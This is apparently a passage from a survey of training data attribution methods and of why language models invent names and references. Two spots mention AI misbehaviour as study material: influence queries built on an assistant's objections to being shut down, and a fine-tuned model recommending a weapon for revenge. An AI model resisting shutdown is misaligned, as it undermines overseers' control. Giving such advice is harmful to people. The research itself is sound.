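Chang and colleagues stored compressed gradients for all 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, used to train a model with 8 billion weights. The index took up 87 terabytes, but new queries don't require recomputing the passages' gradients. At the same rate, an index of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens would need about 3.2 petabytes. TrackStar's compression loses some detail, and because of the rescaling, its scores rank documents but don't predict how much an output's probability would change.

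More recently, researchers have tried to avoid even this computation. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) computed gradient similarities for a sample of documents and trained a small text model to reproduce the resulting rankings. For a target model with 4 billion weights, using the small model was 35 times as fast as computing the gradients, but it worked much less well on kinds of text that it hadn't seen in training.

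### Following the training run

All these methods look only at the finished model, so they ignore when it saw each document. Suppose that training uses one document at a time, that step *t* has learning rate *ηₜ* (which sets the size of the change) and curvature *Hₜ*, and that the document of interest appears only at step *k*. Without it, the weights after *T* steps would differ by approximately

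$$\left[\prod_{t=k+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\eta_k\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The last part is the missing update, and each factor in the product describes how a later step changes its effect. With a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, every later step keeps 90 per cent of the difference, so only 12 per cent is left after 20 steps.

The order of training matters for learned defaults, which arise in post-training. Bae and colleagues point out that the standard formula cannot separate stages of training and assumes that the final weights are optimal for the data from all of them. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stable within each one. In their experiments, it used six saved copies of the model, whereas an exact calculation would need the weights from every step. The approximation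 is less accurate if the gradients or curvature change quickly within a segment.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly by working backwards through every step of training. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, explains that storing every intermediate model would take too much space, so the method saves some of them and reruns short stretches of training to recover the rest. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

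In return, MAGIC predicts the effect of small changes to the training data very accurately. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, repeatedly, each time leaving out a different random 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data. MAGIC's predictions of the resulting losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. The predictions became less accurate as more data was left out, because even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line estimate. In the example with 1, 2 and 6, MAGIC would also predict a rise of 1.

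MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which ordinary training often doesn't do. One remedy is to treat the first few hundred steps as fixed, but then the method can't trace anything to the documents in those steps.

A researcher with a thousand fabricated references would need a thousand of these compute-intensive calculations. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by running MAGIC on carefully chosen mixtures of queries and estimating each query's scores from the results. They tested this on a 92-million-weight language model trained on simple stories.

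| Method | Main cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | A gradient for every document | Curvature |
| EK-FAC | A gradient for every document in each batch of queries, plus the curvature tables | Interactions between layers |
| TrackStar | A gradient for every document, stored in a very large index | Some detail, and the size of the effect |
| SOURCE | Several saved models, with curvature estimates for each segment | Changes within a segment |
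| MAGIC | Three to five training runs per query | Accuracy for large removals, and use on training that isn't smooth |

The 52-billion-weight model from 2023 is larger than any in these later experiments, but Grosse and colleagues searched only part of its training data. Chang and colleagues searched all the training data, but for a model less than a sixth of that size. Ilyas and Engstrom's most exact results for a language model of 2 billion weights cover only fine-tuning. None of these studies combines a model as large as Grosse and colleagues', a search of all its training data, and results as exact as Ilyas and Engstrom's.

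### Asking about an invented name

The choice of *f* determines what the scores measure. If *f* covers a whole reply, the scores may mostly reflect the ordinary sentences around the fabrication. Grosse and colleagues score only the completion's tokens and treat the prompt as given. To trace the name Miriam Oakhurst, a researcher can put everything up to "Dr" in the prompt and score only the name.

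A fabricated reference allows a finer division, because its log-probability is a sum over its fields:

$$\log p(\text{reference}\mid x)=\log p(\text{author}\mid x)+\log p(\text{title}\mid x,\text{author})+\log p(\text{venue}\mid x,\text{author},\text{title})$$

Except in TrackStar, because of its rescaling, a document's influence score for a whole reference is the sum of its scores for the individual fields, such as author and title. Researchers can therefore check whether the same record stands out for every field (distorted recall), a different record for each (recombination), or no record for any (pattern completion). The fields aren't fully separate, though, because the model generates the title after the author's name.

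Another option is to contrast the invented text with a real alternative. If a model has turned "Lindqvist and Moe" into "Lindqvist and Moen", the query could be

$$f(\theta)=\log p(\text{Moen}\mid x)-\log p(\text{Moe}\mid x)$$

where *x* now includes everything before the second surname. Documents that make both surnames more likely, such as Norwegian bibliographies in general, largely cancel out. The remaining scores point to whatever favoured the wrong name over the right one. This works best when there is an obvious right answer. For an expert who doesn't exist, the researcher has to choose a real one for comparison, and each choice may produce a different list of documents.

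Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, used contrastive scores in their work on hallucinations in fine-tuned models. They also subtracted each document's score in the model before fine-tuning from its average score during fine-tuning. This removes associations the model already had, so it could also help find the post-training examples behind a default name. However, they tested whether the method could find training examples that themselves contained hallucinated information, and a fabrication that comes from pattern completion has no such example.

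No query can explain the part of a fabrication that is due to chance. If "Oakhurst" had a probability of 0.2 per cent, the training documents explain why the probability wasn't lower, but not why the software picked "Oakhurst" on that occasion over several hundred other surnames.

### When one rare name dominates the score

Names cause a further problem because a model learns most from tokens it gave a low probability. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the gradient with respect to that token's raw score has size 1 − *p*. This is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99 per cent and 0.999 for one at 0.1 per cent. One improbable surname can therefore contribute as much to a document's gradient as a hundred predictable words.

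In *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, Liu and Yang (2024) trained models on biographies of made-up people and tried to trace personal details in the answers back to the right biography, but influence functions kept returning examples that contained tokens with large gradients. Retraining models without such examples sometimes had an effect close to zero. In a small image classifier, they found that the error in the estimated weights grew in proportion to the size of the gradient.

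Scaling each document's gradient to length 1 doesn't fully solve this. For example, a bibliography might have ten relevant tokens, each with a gradient of length 0.5, all pointing in one direction that has a similarity of 0.3 to the query. An unrelated surname adds a gradient of length 20 at right angles to both that direction and the query. Because the surname's gradient is much longer than the others combined, the document's similarity to the query drops to 0.07. Liu and Yang's correction scales every token's gradient to length 1 before adding them up, which brings the similarity back to 0.30.

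The correction improved their tracing, but it could overcorrect when the output names an invented person. If the surname links a document to the fabrication, its large gradient is evidence of that link, but the correction gives the surname no more weight than a comma.

Researchers have since mostly scaled each document's whole gradient or left out troublesome weights. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar needed its scaling step to avoid retrieving long, irrelevant passages, and it still retrieved some. When their model wrongly answered that "Présent" is in English, one of the top passages repeatedly described an entry as "only available in" English and other languages. Kachler and colleagues also scale whole gradients, and they exclude the weights that represent individual vocabulary items because these add noise. MAGIC has no approximation error that a large gradient could magnify,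 but its straight-line estimate can still fail for an example with a large effect.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues noticed that documents whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often seemed irrelevant, so they marked the most extreme cases as spurious. They didn't know whether these were errors or genuine influences.

### Do models splice their training text together?

Grosse and colleagues mainly asked whether a model's answers are pieces of training text joined together. They examined pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, using queries that ranged from simple facts to an assistant's objections to being shut down.

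They found that influence was uneven but widely spread. For a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 per cent of documents, which is 100,000 documents in a scan of 10 million, accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, depending on the query. For eight queries to the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Adding another copy of a document with a score of 0.1 would make the answer about 10 per cent more likely, which is very little for an answer several sentences long.

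To check that the method could detect copying, the researchers gave the model the beginnings of six famous passages. The top documents always contained the passage itself, but their scores could be tiny. The best match for the opening of *Anna Karenina* scored 0.009, compared with 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address. A low score therefore doesn't rule out memorisation, perhaps because one more copy of a very common sentence barely changes the model.

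The check is also easier than finding the source of a garbled reference. Famous passages occur in many documents, so even a partial search will find some of them. The scan covered ten million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. If the full collection had a trillion tokens, a record that occurred only once would have about a 1 in 200 chance of being in the scan. The results are good evidence against splicing in typical answers, but much weaker evidence against distorted recall of obscure papers.

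Influence also changed with model size. In the smallest model, the top documents for the shutdown answer shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise irrelevant. In the largest model, the top documents included science fiction about a computer pleading with its crew and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic reports that English documents also had more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the query as the models grew. If the trend continued, splicing would describe today's much larger models even less accurately.

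Another experiment used an invented person. The query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", followed by the name Zorald Pfaff. Grosse and colleagues wrote possible training sentences and measured how much each would influence the name. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. Sentences that gave the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone.

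This could affect how models learn references. A bibliography entry usually gives the author before the title, so it should help a model predict a title from an author more than the reverse. When a user asks for a paper on a subject, the model has to go from the subject to an author, and a sentence such as "On tide gauges, see Lindqvist and Moe" would be more useful for that. Grosse and colleagues caution that they measured influence near the final weights, and that a full training run might teach a model to generalise across word order in ways their method misses.

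Chang and colleagues later filled some of the gaps by running more than 5,000 factual queries against a complete pretraining collection, where earlier studies had used fewer than 100 queries and a small part of the data. They found that, as models grew and trained for longer, the influential passages more often stated the fact in question. This fits the trend from 2023, in which larger models also depended less on shared words and more on shared meaning.

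Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5 per cent of these, TrackStar found at least one passage that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was a reasonable alternative. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the query or answer, such as one name. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model was guessing from associations, such as between names and nationalities.

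One of the model's correct answers shows how such a guess might work. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model answered Addis Ababa, but the method's top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a politics professor in California. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian first name, and the same kind of association could supply a plausible surname for an expert who doesn't exist. But the method would also return this passage if it gave too much weight to rare names, so we can't tell from the match alone whether the model was guessing or the method was wrong.

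## Tests of whether influence scores find the right documents

To check an influence score, researchers need to know which training text led the model to produce its output. One way to find out is to remove some of the text, train a second model on the rest, and see what it can no longer do.

### Removing a fact and training again

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this for facts and for points of grammar, using small models built like GPT-2. Their test has four steps:

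1. They choose a target, such as the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and collect the training sentences that contain it.
2. They train one model on all the text and another on the text without those sentences.
3. They keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong, since the removed sentences presumably taught the full model the answer.
4. They rank training sentences by their influence on the answer, and count how many of the top ten come from the removed set.

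To remove a fact, the researchers deleted every sentence that contained both names in it, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences containing only one of the names, but kept them if that name was very common, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole collection. A model had to answer each multiple-choice question correctly when it was worded in three different ways.

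English Wikipedia had enough support for a model to learn 3,221 of the facts. The full model got 20.5 per cent of these right, or about 660, and the model trained after the removal got 17.3 per cent. Only 261 facts went from right to wrong, so the second model still got about 400 of the 660 right. It may have learned some of those from sentences that the filter missed. In other cases it probably chose the right answer from general associations, which could just as easily produce a plausible wrong one.

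About 160 facts went from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the loss of competing answers, since a model can correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic when Warsaw is no longer in the text. But they trained each model only once, with the text in a different order for each, so chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions. The removed sentences may therefore not have been the source of all 261 facts.

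For the questions that passed the third step, the best influence method gave these results:

| What the model had learned | Share of the top ten that came from the removed text |
|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" ("there are few cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("the boy hurt himself") | 30% |
| Facts, in a mixed collection of freely licensed text | 35% |
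| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

The figures for facts are low but far above chance. The ranking covered five million sentences plus the removed ones, so if a fact had 50 supporting sentences, a random top ten would contain 0.0001 of them on average. Still, about three-quarters of the top sentences for a Wikipedia fact didn't state it, even though the questions were chosen because removing the text had changed the answer.

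K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, did best on all four points of grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

Sindlinger and colleagues also sorted the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for Wikipedia facts. Only 19 per cent named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 per cent named just one. Others shared only the relation, such as "capital of", sometimes with a different country. About 22 per cent had no finite verb, for example "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name in such a short sentence a lot of weight.

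For grammar, most of the sentences without the target form were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

### How a document can matter without stating the fact

Keyword search is better than influence scores at finding statements of a fact, at least for simple queries. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar, an influence method, with BM25, the standard keyword search formula, on 5,415 facts and a complete pretraining collection. BM25 returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 84.5 per cent of the facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar.

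The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 per cent on average, compared with 0.83 per cent for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 per cent, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52 per cent.

This comparison probably favours TrackStar, because TrackStar's score estimates something close to the effect of one training step on a passage. The comparison also measures how much a model would learn from training on a passage again, which may differ from how much it learned the first time. Another statement of a fact changes little if the model already predicts that fact confidently.

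Several other routes lead from a passage to an answer it doesn't state:

- The passage makes the answer more likely in general. About 62 per cent of TrackStar's top passages contained at least part of the answer.
- It teaches the form of the relation. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage explained that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw.
- It supports an inference. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess.

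Some matches are simply noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics when the question was where Cadillac was founded.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) searched much further down the ranking in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They scored five million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, then looked for the answers to 40 factual questions in the top 500 documents for each question. They found the answer for 55 per cent of the questions with the 7-billion-weight model and 30 per cent with the 35-billion-weight model.

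These rates depend on more than the accuracy of the influence scores. The five million documents were a sample, so a document stating the answer might not have been among them. The larger model also got more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. And each model answered half of its questions incorrectly, so a document with the right answer might not have supported what the model wrote in those cases.

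Ruis and colleagues also compared whole rankings, which could be more useful for studying fabrications. When they asked for the slope between two points, using different numbers each time, the documents that influenced one answer tended to influence the others. Many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope. They found no such overlap for most factual questions.

Researchers could apply the same comparison to invented names. If the model is completing a pattern, the same staff pages and bibliographies should influence many inventions. The rankings should overlap much less if each invention comes from particular records. Asking about famous people in the same wording would show how much of the overlap comes from the wording.

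### Scores that follow the wrong part of a reply

An influence score for a whole reply can reflect its incidental content. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. When asked about revenge, one model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The training examples with the highest influence scores for this reply were mostly about legal terms, tax relief and food.

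Kowal and colleagues then changed what the score explains. Their quantity is the activity of an internal direction *v* that represents a concept:

$$f(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x;\theta)$$

Here *a* is the model's internal activation on text *x*. With a direction for "evil", the most influential topics became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which fit the harmful part of the reply much better.

A single reply is weak evidence, but Kowal and colleagues also retrained the model without the highest-scoring examples. Across four fine-tuning datasets, their method was better than ordinary influence functions at finding examples whose removal made the model less harmful.

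For an invented person such as Miriam Oakhurst, researchers could score training documents by their effect on the activity of a known-entity feature when the model reads her name, instead of their effect on the probability of the name. That would identify text that led the model to treat the name as familiar, which may be different from the text that supplied the name.

### Planting articles with a known source

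Researchers can also create known sources by adding text to a model's training data. For *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and other things. They trained nine open models further on these articles, asked the models about them, and tested whether search methods could find the article behind each answer.

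The test is harder because it includes specially written "anti-documents", which share an article's subject and style but lack the facts needed for the answer. Tracing a garbled reference is similarly difficult, because many papers share the reference's subject but only one could have supplied its details.

For each model and type of question, Li and colleagues took the best of 11 existing search methods. These put a correct source in the top ten for 37.3 per cent of questions on average, and a ranking model trained for the task did so for 52.2 per cent. The wording of the question made a large difference:

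| Type of question | Best existing method | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

Searching with only the answer often worked poorly. For direct questions to an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it found the source at most 4.3 per cent of the time. Including the question raised the best result to 33.3 per cent. An invented name is also a short answer, so a search for its source should probably include the request that produced it.

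None of these methods is an influence function, and Li and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't show that a document caused an answer. The benchmark also tests recall rather than fabrication, because a model that correctly repeats an article about an imaginary person is reproducing what it was trained on.

### Indirect evidence that holds up after retraining

If documents with high influence scores often don't state the fact, they might still be useful to the model, or the scores might be wrong. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with grammar, where researchers can write filters for sentences that contain a particular form.

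In one test, researchers trained five small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each starting from different random weights. For each of 15 points of grammar, they ranked the sentences by influence using EK-FAC and set aside direct examples of that point. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the text, and retrained the models. For comparison, they also retrained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

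Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more on all 15 points of grammar in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

Removing the indirect evidence for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but on another point by a median of only 0.3. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain this, because removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less.

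The influential sentences did share structure with the test sentences. In one test sentence, a relative clause separated "patients" from "didn't investigate themselves". The influential text included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause.

Dai and colleagues found that direct examples made up less than 19 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for 14 of the 15 points, and 34.1 per cent for the other. So an influence method isn't necessarily wrong when it returns text without the target form.

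These results call for caution because the filters may have missed some direct examples, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The largest losses also tended to occur where the models had learned the grammar poorly. In one case the original accuracy was 31 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so removing the sentences may have changed a bias more than it removed knowledge.

These results apply to tens of thousands of sentences at a time. They don't show that any one sentence mattered, and we wouldn't expect one to if a name came from pattern completion.

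### When no document states the fact

Researchers can at least check whether influential documents state a true fact. Usually no training document states an invented one, so all the evidence is indirect unless the model has repeated somebody else's fabrication. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined cases in which three models invented meetings between historical figures and found that the figures' names rarely appeared in the same training document.

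Keyword search loses its advantage when a model invents a fact, because the training data doesn't state that fact. The search may still find the same words used for something else. When models invented software packages, *HALoGEN* found some of the names in the training data as functions inside other packages or as files in somebody's own project. Those matches suggest possible sources, but nobody removed the matching documents and retrained the models to check.

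If the documents with the highest influence scores each match only half of an invented name, they are weak evidence that the model joined two records. For example, the top documents for "Miriam Oakhurst" might be about other Miriams and the town of Oakhurst. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, two-thirds of the top sentences for true facts also named only one half of the fact, even though sentences naming both were available.

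The number of full matches may be more informative. For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in the collection, nearly 40 per cent of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. For the wrong answers that Chang and colleagues traced, only 7.1 per cent of the top passages supported the answer. This low share fits their view that the model was guessing, but it doesn't show whether the guesses came from a few records or a general pattern.

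### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether an invented name is a recombination, researchers could plant people whose records they control:

1. Write records for a few thousand imaginary researchers, each with a first name, a surname and a subject. Give some surnames to one person and others to ten or a hundred, and add the records to ordinary training text.
2. Train a model and ask it for experts on subjects that no planted person studies. Keep the names that match nobody in the data.
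3. For each invented name, list the suspected sources: records with the same first name, records with the same surname, and the records with the highest influence scores.
4. Train about 40 more models from different random seeds, each without a random half of the planted records.
5. Compare the probability of each part of the name in the models that had a suspected source and the models that didn't.

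Leaving out random halves, as in the 2021 work by Zhang and colleagues, lets the same 40 models test every name. For any one record, about 20 models will have seen it and 20 won't. For any two records, about ten models will have seen both, ten neither, and ten each of them alone. For a surname and a suspected record *B*, the effect is

$$\Delta_B=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{with }B}\log p(\text{surname}\mid x,\text{first name})-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{without }B}\log p(\text{surname}\mid x,\text{first name})$$

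and researchers can calculate the effect on the first name in the same way. They could then read the results like influence scores for separate fields. A different record behind each part of the name would point to recombination, the same record behind both to distorted recall, and no record with more effect than an unrelated one to pattern completion.

Researchers would have to compare the 40 new models with one another. They would have chosen the names because the original model happened to produce them, so any new model would probably be less likely to produce them, whatever it was trained on. If researchers compared the original model with just one retrained model, they could mistake this drop for an effect of the removal.

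Forty models should be enough to detect a strong effect. Suppose the log-probability of a surname varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that removing its source halves the surname's probability, which lowers the log-probability by 0.69. With one model trained with the source and one without, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the effect could easily be chance. With 20 of each, the standard error would fall to 0.16 and the effect would be clear.

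Common surnames are harder to test. If a surname's probability is proportional to the number of records containing it, removing one record out of ten lowers the log-probability by only about 0.1. Researchers would have to average over many surnames to detect an effect that small. As more people share a surname, the effect of a single record should shrink towards zero, and recombination gradually becomes pattern completion.

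Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that deleting data and replacing it test different things. Deleting a whole record removes a first name and a subject along with the surname. Replacing only the surname would test its influence more precisely. Removing everyone who shares the surname would need separate training runs.

The compute needed is manageable for small models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with 67 million weights each in about 5,700 GPU-hours, or 21 GPU-hours per model. At that rate, 40 models would take about 840 GPU-hours. The results might not hold for much larger models, and they would not cover defaults learned in post-training.

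Nobody appears to have run this experiment on invented names, but researchers have done parts of it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on biographies of imaginary people. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people who weren't in the data. Zucchet and colleagues don't establish which people in the training data shape those predictions.

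The removal test closest to this report's subject is by Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model to summarise *New York Times* articles and looked for summaries that named people the article didn't mention. They used these errors and human corrections of them to find suspect training examples, removed those examples and retrained the model. Invented mentions fell by 70 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the best existing method.

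In a separate test, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in training summaries by changing place names, such as "England" to "China". The existing influence method they tried was worse than BM25 at finding these errors, while their own method found nearly all of them.

The examples they removed from the newspaper data were mostly meant to have the same fault, a human-written summary that named someone the article didn't mention. Their result therefore shows where the model learned to add names, but not why it added one name instead of another.

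## Why models fill gaps in rare facts

When a model has no record of a person or a paper, it often makes one up instead of indicating that the information is missing. It does this partly for a statistical reason, which is that a model trained only to predict text must give some probability to facts absent from its training text. Associations between words in that text then help determine which false name or title it produces.

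### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere. But no rule gives a stranger's birthday or the year *The Shining* came out, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). A model can learn such facts only from text that states them.

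You can estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear in it once. Suppose a collection contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. If you remove one at random and look for the same person in the rest, you will find nothing only if that person's birthday appeared in the collection once. The share of statements that appear once therefore estimates how often a new statement would be about someone the collection doesn't cover. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

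Suppose that in a collection of birthday statements, 20 million people appear once and 10 million appear eight times each. One-off statements then make up 20 per cent of the collection, although two-thirds of the people appear only once. About 20 per cent of new birthday statements will be about people the model has never seen, so a model that matches the distribution of text must give them 20 per cent of its probability. It cannot tell which of 365 dates is right for any of these people. On average, 364 out of 365 of its statements about them will be false, for an overall error rate of 19.9 per cent.

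In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for questions and answers. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share whose question appears only once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *δ* measures miscalibration (explained below). In the birthday example, *E* is 364 and the two middle terms come to 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A model with no miscalibration must therefore get at least 18.0 per cent of the answers wrong. The paper also proves that some calibrated model would get no more than 20.1 per cent wrong, so the bound is close to the best possible. It needs a lot of data, though. With a million statements the guaranteed error rate falls to 7.7 per cent, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees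 nothing.

The proof relies on several conditions:

- Each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- The training data contain no false answers.
- Users ask questions in the same proportions as the training text.
- There is only one way to write each answer.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contain mistakes, users ask unusual questions or an answer has several wordings. But patterns in real facts could reduce the errors. For example, a surname gives some information about where a person was born, though almost none about their birthday.

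The original 2023 bound covers only text that a model generates without a question. It also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that ratio is 1 to 364, so the bound loses 82 percentage points and becomes useless. For references, which have far more false combinations than true ones, the subtraction is negligible. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under weaker assumptions the subtraction also grows with the size of the training set, until the bound is again useless.

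### Abstention and calibration

*δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates above 1/*E* and how often they are the answer in the training distribution. A weather forecaster passes a similar test if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. Kalai and colleagues show that if *δ* isn't zero, making all these answers slightly more or less likely would reduce the training loss. Pretraining should therefore bring *δ* close to zero.

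Here are three models that know every birthday in the example's training data but treat unseen people differently:

| What the model does about unseen people | Wrong answers overall | *δ* |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 19.9% | 0 |
| Always answers "1 January" | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0% | 20% |

The last model doesn't violate the bound, because its *δ* cancels out the share of one-off facts. It is miscalibrated because the training text in this example never has "I don't know" where a birthday should be. But miscalibration alone doesn't reduce errors, since the model that always answers "1 January" is wrong as often as the calibrated one.

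Kalai and colleagues conclude that these errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. A database that gave its stored answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. Post-training can teach a model to abstain if the model has some internal check on whether a name is familiar. Scoring rules that reward guessing discourage this.

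### Why references should be easier than birthdays

Kalai and Vempala don't think their bound explains fabricated references. Authors list their papers on personal and university web pages, and several indexes copy the details, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears more than once. They suggest that a model may instead lack the capacity to store so many papers along with everything else.

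The bound describes the lowest error rate any calibrated model could achieve, including one that remembers everything it has seen even once. Real models may need many repetitions. If a model reliably recalls only facts that appear at least 50 times in its training text, it won't reliably recall a paper mentioned 40 times, and its error rate can be far higher than the share of facts that appear only once.

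The argument fits invented people better, because a clinic's real director might appear on only one staff page. But the proof assumes that every question has a right answer, so the bound doesn't cover a request for an expert on a subject that nobody studies.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how one-off facts affect hallucination by controlling how often facts repeat. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The models generated each field based only on the one before it. As the share of records that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the error rate could stay below the share of one-off records.

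These simple models can only recombine parts of real records. Every pair of neighbouring fields in a false record comes from a real one, and errors arise at fields that can be followed by more than one value, such as a co-star with two films. A large language model uses all the preceding text, so it may invent records in other ways.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Repeating 5 per cent of the biographies late in training, to give them ten times the usual weight, reduced false output by about 40 per cent in T5-small. In two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent, while late repetition increased it. These figures cover biographies the models wrote unprompted, so a model could improve just by writing about the repeated people more often. When asked about particular people, T5-small was about as accurate as before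 the repetition, but without it the model would have kept improving slowly.

### How many citations does a model need?

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) used citation counts to estimate how often a paper must appear in training text before a model can recall it. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computing topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 matched nothing. Niimi (2026) analyses the same 100 references in a longer paper, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

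For references that matched a real paper, Niimi measured how similar the generated details were to the real ones. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 starts to memorise papers at about 90 citations and recalls them almost word for word above roughly 1,000.

The correlation is strong, but the evidence for a threshold at 1,000 is weak. The longer paper gives the exact figure as 1,248, the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references. This doesn't mean that references to more highly cited papers are usually correct, and Niimi's examples include errors for papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. At 1,248 citations, Niimi's fitted line predicts a similarity of only 0.76, and one printed reference scores 0.80 despite having invented co-authors and the wrong journal, volume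 and pages.

Niimi also split the references at the median of 818 citations and scored each one 0 if invented, 1 if partly correct and 2 if correct. The average was 1.25 in the upper half and 0.73 in the lower half. But this comparison includes the 17 invented papers, which can't have citations. If Niimi counted them all in the lower half, they account for most of the difference, because the real papers there would average 1.09. The references to 3 of those 34 real papers would be entirely correct, compared with 12 of the 49 in the upper half, so about three-quarters of the references to the better-known papers would still contain an error.

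Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of repetition in training text. Niimi collected them in October 2025, 16 months after GPT-4.1's stated knowledge cutoff, and some papers on fast-moving topics probably gained many citations in between. A paper can also have many citations in journals missing from the training data, or few citations but many mentions in blogs and course notes. The sample also contains only papers that the model named. If an invented title resembled a real one by chance, the real paper would probably have few citations, because most papers do. Such matches would create a link between low citation counts and low similarity even if memorization had no effect.

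A better test would use a model with open training data, such as Olmo 3. Researchers could pick papers at random, count how often each title appears with its authors in the training text, and then ask the model for the missing details.

### Which details go wrong

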